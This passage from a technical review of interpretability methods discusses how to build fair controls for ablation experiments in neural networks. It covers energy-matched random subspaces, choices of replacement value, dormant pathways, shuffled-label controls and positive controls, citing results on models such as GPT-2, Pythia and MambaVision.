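The larger control stays at 2,705 directions for every strength above 1, apparently because no unselected directions were left, so it no longer matches the target's energy. Even at a strength of 1 it deletes 45% of the layer, yet accuracy rose slightly. The test only requires choosing between five answers, so it can miss damage to the model. Quemy compressed the final layer of six language models and found that they needed 70 to 90% of its width to keep perplexity within 5% of normal. The same control might do much more harm on ordinary text.

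The size of the effect may depend on which tasks supply the directions. When the experimenters fitted the shared directions without the task under test, deleting them lowered CommonsenseQA accuracy only from 54.1% to 50.0%. The effect was clearer when the model wrote out its answers. Deleting the directions then lowered average accuracy over eight tasks from 27.4% to 15.1%, while the control lowered it only to 27.1%.

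*DecodeShare* also tried to repair the answers that the deletion had changed. Putting the shared component back at every step necessarily repaired all of them, because it restores the original activation. Patching along random subspaces at layer 10 repaired 5.3% of the changed answers in Llama-2-7B and 49.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, so a random subspace can be close to neutral in one model and far from neutral in another.

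### Single directions with matched controls

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched the removed length token by token in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They asked whether models trained on images use image-related directions even when reading only text. In Chameleon-7B, they took the direction between the average text-token and image-token embeddings and deleted it from the first eight layers.

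They tested the model on 250 questions about following directions on a grid and 250 about evaluating logical expressions. Their score is the change in accuracy on the logic questions minus the change on the navigation questions, so it is positive if accuracy falls more on navigation. Deleting the vision-language axis gave a score of 15.2 points, with a 95% interval from 10.0 to 20.5. As a control, they deleted each of 20 random directions, rescaling the vector removed at every token to the length of the one removed for the axis. These scores averaged −1.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none reached the axis's score.

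This is good evidence that the selective harm to navigation does not come from removed energy alone. It does not show that the matched random deletions were harmless, because a deletion that damages both tasks equally scores zero. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports 32.0 points for the same layers and strength. The rescaling may have reversed components here too. In a layer of width 4,096, the activation's component along a random direction is typically 1/64 as long as the activation itself. If the component along the axis were one-tenth as long as the activation, the control would need a strength of about 6 to match it.

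Results from Liquid, another of their models, show how precisely a control may have to match the target's energy. Deleting an axis from seven layers at a strength of 0.50 gave a score of 5.6 points, while a strength of 0.55 gave 40.0. Full strength damaged both kinds of task. Going from 0.50 to 0.55 removes only about 21% more energy at a given layer, so near such a threshold, a control that misses the target's energy by 20% could seem much weaker or stronger than the target for that reason alone.

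Jiang's variance-matched controls, which allowed a mismatch of up to 20%, were far from such a threshold, because they caused a relative drop of at most 0.004 in all 32 combinations of task, model and layer.

Jiang also explains how a probe direction can have too little energy to test. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before they train a probe. To convert the probe's weights back, they divide each weight by the same standard deviation, which enlarges the weights of coordinates that hardly vary. The activation may have almost no energy along the resulting direction. Jiang therefore interprets a one-direction ablation only if the direction has at least three times the energy of a random one. This rule excludes the pretrained Mamba model on Parity, where the ratio averaged 1.0 and deleting the direction lowered accuracy by only 0.02%.

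Jiang's INLP controls remove the same number of directions as the target deletions, but not necessarily the same amount of energy. This difference in energy is limited when both remove most of the directions. If both remove 100 of 128, the target deletion can remove at most 1.28 times as much energy as its control does on average. If both remove 32, it can remove up to four times as much, so energy could explain more of the difference between their effects.

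### The puzzle of sparse autoencoder errors

Comparing two perturbations of equal length can still be unfair. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced each activation in GPT-2 small with an SAE's reconstruction and, for comparison, with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because SAEs seemed to lose specifically the information the model uses.

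The random points lay in uniformly random directions, whereas real activations vary mostly along a few directions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with two more realistic kinds of noise: the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. At equal length, both changed predictions more than uniform noise did, and about as much as the SAE errors. The covariance-based noise matched the SAE errors nearly exactly at layer 6, but results varied considerably at other layers. Most of the anomaly arose because the uniform noise used as a baseline had unusually little effect on predictions.

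The SAE's individual features also looked important when compared with uniform noise. Every kind of SAE feature that Lee and Heimersheim tested changed predictions more than uniformly random directions did. Some kinds had a larger effect than the covariance-based noise, and others had a smaller one.

They also corrected a flaw in Heimersheim's earlier work with Mendel on activation plateaus. Those experiments moved each activation x towards a random activation y along the direction y − x, which contains −x, so the movement partly deleted the original activation. These movements did more damage than noise of the same length without the −x term. The flaw also explains most of an earlier finding that moving towards a real activation does more than moving towards a random one, since the difference almost disappeared without the −x term.

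A projection ablation removes part of the original activation. Adding noise leaves the original activation in place, so it may be too mild a control, even if the noise has the right length and covariance. A closer control also removes part of the activation.

The same concern applies to SAE errors. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. SAE errors are therefore partly systematic, and noise drawn from unrelated activations does not reproduce the systematic part. The remaining, nonlinear part may be of a different kind, so a single noise baseline may not suit both parts.

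## What to put in place of the removed part

Projection ablation sets an activation's component in the deleted subspace to zero, and later layers compute with that zero as they would with any other value. An experimenter could instead insert the component's average, its value on another input, or a constant chosen to do as little damage as possible. The choice can change the measured damage severalfold, both for a targeted subspace and for its random controls.

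### Four replacement values

Let P = QQᵀ be the projection onto the deleted subspace, μ the mean activation over a dataset, and h̃ the activation from another input drawn at random. The optimal constant a\* is the vector in the subspace that gives the lowest average loss when it replaces Ph on every input.

| Replacement | Ablated activation | Mean squared length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | h − Ph | V + M |
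| Dataset mean | h − Ph + Pμ | V |
| Resampled value | h − Ph + Ph̃ | 2V |
| Optimal constant | h − Ph + a\* | V + squared distance from a\* to Pμ |

V is the removed variance, and M is the squared length of Pμ, the constant offset inside the subspace. Resampling gives an expected squared change of 2V because Ph and Ph̃ vary independently around the same mean. For a random subspace of rank k, V and M average k/d of their values over the full space, so the choice of replacement also changes the null baseline. If damage is proportional to the squared change, the baseline is twice as large with resampling as with mean replacement.

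None of the four replacements leaves information about the current input in the subspace. Refitting a probe cannot distinguish zero from the mean, because the new probe's bias term can absorb the constant Pμ. Any difference in damage between these two replacements must therefore come from the inserted value.

### A direction with a constant offset

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) describes a case where zeroing misleads. Suppose activations always have a large, nearly constant component along a direction u. This component carries almost no information about the input, but a later computation may rely on it as a bias term. Zeroing it removes the bias and raises the loss, so u looks important. Replacing it with its mean leaves the bias in place, and the loss barely changes.

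For example, suppose a layer has width 4,096 and its activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Their mean is 20 along u and zero along every direction perpendicular to u. A later neuron fires when the sum of another feature and the component along u exceeds 20. Setting that component to zero silences the neuron on nearly every input, while setting it to its mean of 20 leaves the neuron working almost as before. The table gives the mean squared change to the activation.

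| Replacement | Deleting u | Deleting a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 401 | 1.1 |
| Dataset mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled value | 2 | 2 |

Zeroing a random direction rarely reproduces the effect of zeroing u, because a random direction holds on average only 1/4,096 of the mean vector's squared length, or about 0.1 units out of 400. Only one draw in a hundred would hold more than about 0.65 units. A random subspace would need 2,048 dimensions to hold half of the squared length on average. Rank-matched controls would therefore make u look special under zeroing, even though u carries no more information than they do.

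A fitted direction can have this advantage without pointing along the mean vector. If its cosine with the mean vector is 0.1, it accounts for 1% of the squared offset, which is 41 times the average for a random direction at this width. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that the origin is not a meaningful default, since typical activations are often far from it. In one recurrent language model, zeroing the component along a fitted direction turned the output into nonsense, while restoring a constant offset along that direction kept the output coherent.

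The mean can also be a poor replacement value. In a model with massive activations, a coordinate may reach 8,000 at the first token and stay near zero elsewhere. If one token in a thousand is a first token, the coordinate's mean is about 8, which is typical of neither first tokens nor later ones. Computing a separate mean for each position avoids this.

### When zero does less harm than the mean

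Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) got the opposite result in an early comparison. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, they deleted growing sets of feature maps, the channels of an image network, to test how much networks depend on individual units. In 11-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, so they used zero for all their ablations.

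The activation function probably explains the difference. These networks used ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so a unit normally outputs zero when it has not detected its feature. If a unit outputs 10 on 5% of images and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. Fixing many units at their means therefore makes many features appear weakly present at once. In a residual stream, a value of zero along an arbitrary direction does not indicate that a feature is absent.

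Resampling avoids values that never occur, since every inserted component comes from a real activation. But that component may still combine unnaturally with the rest of the current activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with activations that fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that such swaps eventually leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinates. Leaving the region is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, so distance alone does not show that an ablation is invalid.

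### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) start from the premise that an ablation should measure how well the model could have done without a component. They distinguish two ways a replacement causes damage. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later layers into a state that did not occur in training.

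If a classifier with two equally likely inputs reads the answer entirely from one component, the lowest average loss it can reach without that component is ln 2, or about 0.69, by giving each label a probability of one half. Resampling inserts the other input's value half the time. The classifier then gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and this spoofing raises the average loss from 0.69 to infinity.

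Li and Janson's remedy is to replace the component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant is a. Any other replacement that does not depend on the input, including a random one, has an average loss equal to the average of g over the values it inserts, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g. All these replacements delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

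They found the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They compared replacements for the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that appears only once. Loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The last row shows a counterfactual replacement, which takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names.

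| Replacement | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Dataset mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled value | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, using a better constant than the mean removes two-thirds of the loss under mean replacement. Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of the first four methods by definition, but the definition doesn't determine the size of the gap. The rank correlation is a separate check because the counterfactual values are not fitted. The check is imperfect because a counterfactual sentence keeps most of the original words and so preserves some information about the input.

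The mean is the best constant to substitute if all later computation is linear and the loss is squared error. For similar reasons, it should be close to optimal for a low-rank random deletion, where the second-order expansion of the loss holds, provided the curvature does not depend on the deleted component. Fitting a constant instead of using the mean should matter more for large deletions and for targets with large components.

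Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to find circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. When they kept 1,000 connections and ablated the rest, their best circuit's loss was 62% lower with optimal ablation than with mean replacement, and 88% lower than with resampling.

A later benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit. It used several replacements to rank connections by importance, then measured how closely circuits built from the top-ranked connections matched the full model, with a score of zero meaning a perfect match.

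| Replacement used for ranking | GPT-2 small, names task | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names task | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The test favours counterfactual values, because Mueller and colleagues also used them to evaluate the finished circuits. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the mean and the optimal constant identified its connections slightly better than counterfactual values did. The benchmark also doesn't fully test Li and Janson's method, because Mueller and colleagues saved computation by fitting the constants separately from the circuits and estimating each connection's effect from gradients. They report that optimal ablation becomes intractable as models grow.

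### Dormant pathways

A replacement can also change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues found this in subspace patching (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, 2024). In this form of resampling, the experimenter chooses a donor input, copies a component of its activation into another input's activation, and checks whether the output changes to match the donor's.

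Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the third coordinate carries the signal. The first coordinate doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input of 5 into an input of 1 adds 2 to each of the first two coordinates, because the components along v differ by 4/√2. This turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if v carried the number. In fact, the difference between the inputs came from the ignored coordinate and affected the output through the dormant one.

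Ablating v has a similar effect. Zeroing the component along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), which makes the output zero for every x, although a new probe could still read x from the third coordinate. Setting the component to any other constant also makes the output constant, so optimal ablation does not help. Deleting a random direction would reduce the output by only a third on average, so ablating v would have a larger effect than its random control. Yet deleting the whole subspace spanned by the first two coordinates, which contains v, leaves the output unchanged.

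*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for parts of a model's weights, where removing two parts together may be harmless even if removing either one alone is not. It trains its decomposition so that the parts it identifies as unimportant can be ablated in any combination, including those optimised to do the most damage, which is the opposite of choosing the mildest replacement.

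Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the names task. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of one feed-forward block so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part that the block's output weights map to zero. Patching the block's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened this preference. For a direction trained in the residual stream, the reductions were 140.7% before the corresponding removal and 127.5% after it. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream for such experiments because no information can bypass it through a skip connection.

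Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the toy network's third coordinate, which carries the signal. Removing the part of that direction that the output layer ignores leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would wrongly reject this direction. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the feed-forward direction reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. The toy calculation shows that a drop in this test does not prove that a pathway is dormant, but it does not explain why patching one direction had a large effect when patching the whole activation had almost none.

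How often this happens in practice is still uncertain. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt. They then trained directions to change which pronoun a model chose. For the types of planted pathway that push individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% in one setting, a grammar task where the search had to avoid the most obvious directions. Checking for neurons outside their usual range can miss pathways that keep every neuron within it, so these figures may be too low.

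Trained directions readily find dormant pathways, so the trained constant used in optimal ablation might activate one too. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but think it unlikely on complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many unused mechanisms. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation.

### The baseline still has to be measured

Li and Janson interpret an optimal loss near zero as evidence that a component provides no information relevant to the task. A loss above zero is harder to interpret for a subspace, because in a layer with superposition, an unrelated subspace contains parts of many features, and no constant can restore what varies from input to input. Belrose and colleagues replaced the components along single directions with their means at one layer of Pythia-410M. Even the least influential directions changed the model's predictions by at least 0.002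 bits. Kousar and Zia also used the mean in their block ablations, yet shuffled changes of the same size did about as much damage in MambaVision.

Random controls are therefore still necessary, and they need the same replacement method as the target. With optimal ablation, each random subspace needs its own constant, fitted on the same data and for the same number of steps as the target's. If only the target gets a fitted constant and the controls get the mean, ablating the target will look less damaging than it should relative to the controls, and a subspace that the network uses may seem no more important than a random one.

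## Controls built from shuffled labels, other models and real features

A uniformly random subspace controls for geometry but not for the procedure used to fit the target subspace. That procedure may find directions that matter to the network even if the concept does not. Refitting the subspace on shuffled labels tests for this. Other controls use directions that a network learned, taken from a second model or from features unrelated to the concept.

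### Refitting on shuffled labels

Eftekharizadeh ran both a shuffled-label control and a geometric control in experiments with misleading cues. Telling three models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made them choose it 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations credited the cue at most 6.4% of the time.

To find a trace of the cue in the activations, Eftekharizadeh recorded two activations per question, one when the cue named option X and one when it named another wrong option. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever is specific to the question. Eftekharizadeh then used least squares to fit a vector for each option letter, and took the difference between two letters' vectors as the direction for that pair of options. For the shuffled-label control, Eftekharizadeh randomly permuted the letters for each training question and repeated the fit on the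 same activations. The geometric control was a random direction sampled according to the covariance of the activations.

In Llama-3.2-3B, deleting the fitted direction had a small but clear effect on the start of the explanation, 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. The covariance-based directions had less effect, although deleting them typically removed a component 1.9 times as long. The shuffled-label directions removed about as much as the fitted one (0.83 to 1.04 times the length) and reproduced most of its effect. Eftekharizadeh had set the limit for this share at 50% in advance, so the fitted direction failed the test.

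The shuffled directions may still contain information about the cue. With at most seven option letters, the differences between the letters' vectors span at most six dimensions, which account for about 95% of the variation in the recorded activation differences. A shuffled fit is a weighted sum of the same activation differences, so most of it should lie in those dimensions. Deleting it may therefore remove part of the cue's representation, but for the wrong pair of options. The failed test shows that the effect was not specific to the fitted pair, but not that deleting directions without cue information would have the same effect.

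Refitting also doesn't guarantee that the control changes the activation by the same amount as the target. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the component along the fitted direction with its value under the other cue. The effect exceeded both controls in all three repetitions and met the preset criterion. However, the change along the fitted direction was about three times as large as along the shuffled-label directions and about twelve times as large as along the covariance-based ones. Although all the directions had length one, the activations differed more between cues along the fitted direction. Eftekharizadeh reports this imbalance, which could explain why the effect met the criterion.

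### Shuffled directions that resemble the target

*SteerCheck* measured how much of a target direction survives shuffling. Its targets are steering vectors, but the same problem affects deletions. The target comes from n pairs of texts, one showing a behaviour and the other not. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations in pair i, the target is the average of these differences. A sign-randomised control reverses each difference with probability one half, as if the two texts had swapped labels, and then averages:

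v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is 1 or −1

If every pair had the same difference d, v would be a multiple of d whatever the signs, so after normalisation the control would be either the target or its negative.

More generally, let u be the target's direction. The component of v along u has a standard deviation of rms(dᵢᵀu)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs, and the length of v is about rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. The factor √n cancels, so the cosine between the control and the target has a standard deviation of about

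A = rms(dᵢᵀu) / rms(|dᵢ|)

Collecting more pairs does not reduce A. A is largest when the pairs agree, so sign-randomised controls resemble the target more closely when the activations represent the concept more consistently.

*SteerCheck* tested this on a direction in Qwen3-14B that makes the model less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. It drew 320 controls of each of three kinds and scaled every vector so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The target direction raised the behaviour score by 4.23.

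| Control | Standard deviation of cosine with target | Share with cosine above 0.5 | 95th percentile of effect | Controls that beat the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within eight high-variance directions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 |

The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.606 for the sign-randomised controls, close to the measured 0.577. All four controls that had a larger effect than the target had cosines above 0.80 with it. Across the sign-randomised controls, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. In 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

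By the preset criterion, the target's average effect beat the first two kinds of control but not the sign-randomised ones. *SteerCheck* does not dismiss that comparison. If the labels within a pair are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, the test is valid no matter how similar the directions are. But a target can fail the test because the strongest controls are nearly identical to it, so failure does not mean that unrelated directions would work as well as the target.

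The resemblance is a bigger problem for ablation than for steering, because deleting −u removes the same component as deleting u, whereas steering along −u reverses the effect of steering along u. For ablation, about half of the sign-randomised directions would therefore count as close to the target, twice the share in the table. The average squared cosine with the target is about 0.33 across all sign-randomised directions, compared with 0.0002 for uniformly random ones.

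One remedy is to reverse exactly half of the differences, so that the part they share cancels. *SteerCheck* did this in a later experiment, with eight reversals in every block of 16 pairs. Another remedy is to ignore the pairing and shuffle the labels of individual activations. The difference between the means of two random halves then has a variance along each direction proportional to the activations' variance there. Its expected squared cosine with the target is therefore about the target's share of the total variance. For a target with 2 to 5% of the variance, the typical cosine is only 0.14 to 0.22. However, unpaired shuffling brings back differences between texts that the original procedure had cancelled.

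### A subspace from another model

A control can also come from a second network that learned the same task. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one-layer transformers of width 128 to add numbers modulo 113, each in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. For each language, they averaged the activations for each of the 113 answers and took the eight directions along which these averages varied most.

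Riemenschneider and Frank deleted one language's subspace from the final activation while keeping the mean activation. This lowered accuracy in the other language by 0.989 on average over 20 models, so both languages depended on nearly the same eight dimensions. As a control, they instead deleted the subspace fitted to the same language in a separately trained model. This lowered accuracy by only 0.001, although the fitting procedure was the same and the other model had also mastered the task.

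The independent-model control is less strict than it seems, because training runs with different starting weights can place the same information along unrelated directions. Riemenschneider and Frank measured the overlap between two subspaces as the average cosine of the angles between them, and found 0.944 for the two languages in one model, 0.216 for subspaces from separate models and 0.211 for random subspaces. The other model's subspace was therefore geometrically almost random, and ablating a random subspace would remove about 6% of an activation's squared length. The control confirms that solving the task does not lead every model to use the same directions. It would be much stricter for models that share their starting weights, such as two fine-tuned versions of one language model.

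Even with this control, the ablation detects that two computations share a subspace, but not whether they use it in the same way. The large drop in accuracy does not show that the two languages represented each number in the same way, because the activations for corresponding answers had an average cosine of only 0.015. When Riemenschneider and Frank also trained models to pick the larger of two numbers, the average cosine rose to 0.843, but deleting the other language's subspace did about as much damage as before (0.979).

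### Features matched for activity

Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which the model itself learned, can serve as controls. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* used them to study self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B. The experimenters pushed the model off topic by adding an irrelevant feature to its activations while it answered. In 3.8% of responses, the model interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer.

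Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered this rate to 2.8%, from about 185 to 137 of nearly 4,900 responses. Setting the activity-matched random features to zero gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original. Zeroing the self-correction features hardly changed the quality of first attempts, so general damage to the model's answers is unlikely to explain the drop. On new questions, zeroing these features reduced self-correction by 30 to 45%.

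Unlike random directions, these controls have substantial energy without rescaling. They match the targeted features in activity but not in how they were selected. The experimenters found the 26 targeted features by searching for differences between answers paired with their own questions and answers paired with other questions. A closer control would run the same search on two groups of randomly paired answers and delete the features it returned.

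About half of the 26 targeted features were more active on off-topic text, and the rest were less active. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the features as a group, but does not establish that any one of them detects off-topic text.

### Permuted and sign-flipped changes in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia ablated blocks in MambaVision, a model that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ over 256 reference images adds the change Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. They built their controls from this targeted change.

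The shuffled null applies the same permutation to the coordinates of Δ for every image and position. The sign-flip null instead reverses the sign of each coordinate with probability one half. Both nulls preserve the length of Δ. The sign-flipped change has the same sign as the real change in about half the coordinates and the opposite sign in the others, so the two are perpendicular on average.

In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging block ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points when the block's output was replaced with the average. An ordinary ablation study would rank that block as the most important. But the shuffled null lowered accuracy by 1.29 points and the sign-flip null by 1.35. Changes unrelated to the block's computation did at least as much harm, so its high ranking reflects its location and the size of the change.

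Some locations were far more sensitive than others. Ablating one attention block caused a drop of 0.58 points, compared with 0.08 for one Mamba block, although the two changes were about the same size relative to the residual stream. Kousar and Zia cannot attribute this difference to the type of block, because all the Mamba blocks come before the attention blocks within each stage of MambaVision.

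The table compares MambaVision with two image classifiers that use only attention. The content share is the typical difference between real and shuffled damage, corrected for sampling noise, divided by the typical real damage. It is zero if the shuffled damage matches the real damage for every block, and one if the differences are as large as the real damage.

| Model | Mean loss per block (points) | Blocks where real damage was clearly greater | Blocks where null damage was clearly greater | Content share |
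|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 6 | 2 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 5 | 2 | 0.91 |

The real and shuffled ablations damaged MambaVision by nearly the same number of percentage points, partly because both did too little damage for a large difference to appear. As a proportion of the damage, MambaVision's content share is comparable to Swin-T's, although the estimate for MambaVision-B is indistinguishable from noise. MambaVision differs in its robustness to losing any one block.

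The comparison also depends on the images and the reference averages. When Kousar and Zia used larger images and recomputed the reference averages for that size, real ablations did 0.23 points more damage on average than their nulls. The difference disappeared when they reused the averages from smaller images, because the mismatched averages added an unnatural component to both kinds of change and hid the effect of the blocks' content. On images with added noise, real ablation of some early Mamba blocks did up to 4.1 points more damage than the null.

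### Whether the null is abnormal for the network

In the first layer of DeiT-Small, real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can put a large value into a coordinate that is normally small, producing an activation that later layers have never received. The null then measures how badly the network handles unfamiliar input, and that damage can mask a real effect of the block's content.

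The same problem could have made the real and null damage look equal in MambaVision, so Kousar and Zia compared nulls with different weaknesses. The sign-flip null cannot move a large value into a small coordinate, yet its average damage across blocks differed from the real damage by only 0.005 points (90% interval −0.036 to 0.030). The two nulls also ranked the blocks similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

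They then replaced each block's output with its output for another image, so every inserted vector was one the block really produces. This ranked the blocks almost exactly as the real ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96, and lowered accuracy by 0.18 points more on average. The greater damage is expected, because resampling changes the output more than replacing it with the mean does.

Resampled outputs can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the activation, and they cannot be used to test whether real and null damage are equal, because the changes differ in length. Even so, an abnormal null is unlikely to have produced the near-equality in MambaVision, since unusually large coordinates cannot explain the sign-flip result and artificial outputs cannot explain the resampling result.

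### Blocks that matter only together

A block's content can matter even if ablating it does no more harm than the null. Kousar and Zia showed this by ablating all blocks of one type at once. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points for the smallest MambaVision model.

| Blocks ablated | Sum of losses one at a time | Loss together | Null, separate shuffles | Null, shared shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
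| Six Mamba blocks | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Six attention blocks | 3.0 | 20.6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

Ablating the six attention blocks together did seven times as much damage as the total from ablating each one separately. The null controls did much less damage, so the size of the combined change does not explain the result. When only one block is missing, the others apparently make up for most of its contribution, much as a second copy of a feature can hide the loss of the first.

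Shuffling each block's change separately makes the group null too mild. Real changes from different blocks may point in similar directions and add up in the residual stream, while separately shuffled changes tend not to. Using one permutation for all blocks in a stage preserves that alignment and nearly doubled the null damage for the attention blocks. The alignment explained most of the extra damage from ablating neighbouring pairs. Among the four most strongly interacting pairs, ablating only one still caused clearly more damage than its aligned null.

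### When a test misses a known effect

If ablating a target has no more effect than ablating its controls, the target may be unimportant, or the test may be too weak to detect its effect. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a positive control, an ablation they already expect to have an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how tests treat candidates with no real effect and whether they can detect real effects.

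Its simplest example comes from physics, where simplified descriptions of a system are often required to predict their own future. A description that maps every state to zero does this perfectly but contains no information about the system. It passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, which shows why a test needs null candidates.

However, rejecting null candidates is not enough. The study trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. It accepted a label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features failed this test, but they were easy to reject because they scored at most 1.2, while the highest-scoring real features scored between 137 and 187.

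The experimenters then checked the accepted labels by ablating each feature's contribution and testing whether predictions of its token suffered more than other predictions did. Each feature had up to three control features from the same layer, with similar activity but a different associated token. As a positive control, they deleted the activation direction to which the token's score was most sensitive, given by the score's gradient. The table gives the percentage of features or directions in each category.

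| Layer | Labelled features that passed | Matched features that passed | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24 | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42 | 2 | 7 | 93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58 | 0 | 55 | 19 |

Of all 405 features with enough data, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The labels therefore carry information about what the features do, but more than half of the features failed. A failure is weaker evidence against a label if the test often misses real effects.

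Suppose a feature has a prior probability π of having the effect, the test detects a real effect with probability s, and it reports a false one with probability f. After a negative result, the probability that the effect exists is

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

In the two Pythia-160M layers, the test detected 90% of the positive controls. If its sensitivity to real effects, s, is also 0.90, the prior probability of a real effect, π, is 0.5, and the false-positive rate, f, is 0.005, then a negative result lowers the probability of a real effect from 50% to 9%. If s were 0.07, a negative result would lower it only to 48%.

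The 7% detection rate in Pythia-410M does not necessarily mean that the test was unable to detect effects there, since 42% of the labelled features at the same layer passed. The positive control itself failed, because in 93% of cases deleting the gradient direction harmed predictions of the chosen token less than other predictions. A gradient predicts the effect of a small push along a direction, but deletion removes the component already there. If that component was lowering the token's score, deleting it would raise the score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* therefore excludes both Pythia-410M layers from its estimate of the test's sensitivity. The estimate still depends on that choice, because the study used the same score to judge whether the positive controls were valid and whether the test had detected them.

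A negative result can also come from the choice of intervention. When the experimenters activated features where they were normally inactive, instead of removing them, 65% of the features passed. 70% passed under at least one of the two interventions. The experimenters ran no matched controls for activation, so some of the additional passes may not be specific to the labels.

A positive control can use a different model if the code and intervention are the same. Kousar and Zia measured how much MambaVision relies on selection, the ability of Mamba blocks to adjust what they store based on the input. Replacing these adjustments with fixed averages in all six Mamba blocks lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, compared with 3.9 points for ablating the blocks. To check that the method could detect a strong dependence on selection, they ran it on a Mamba language model that had to copy random sequences.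 Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero.

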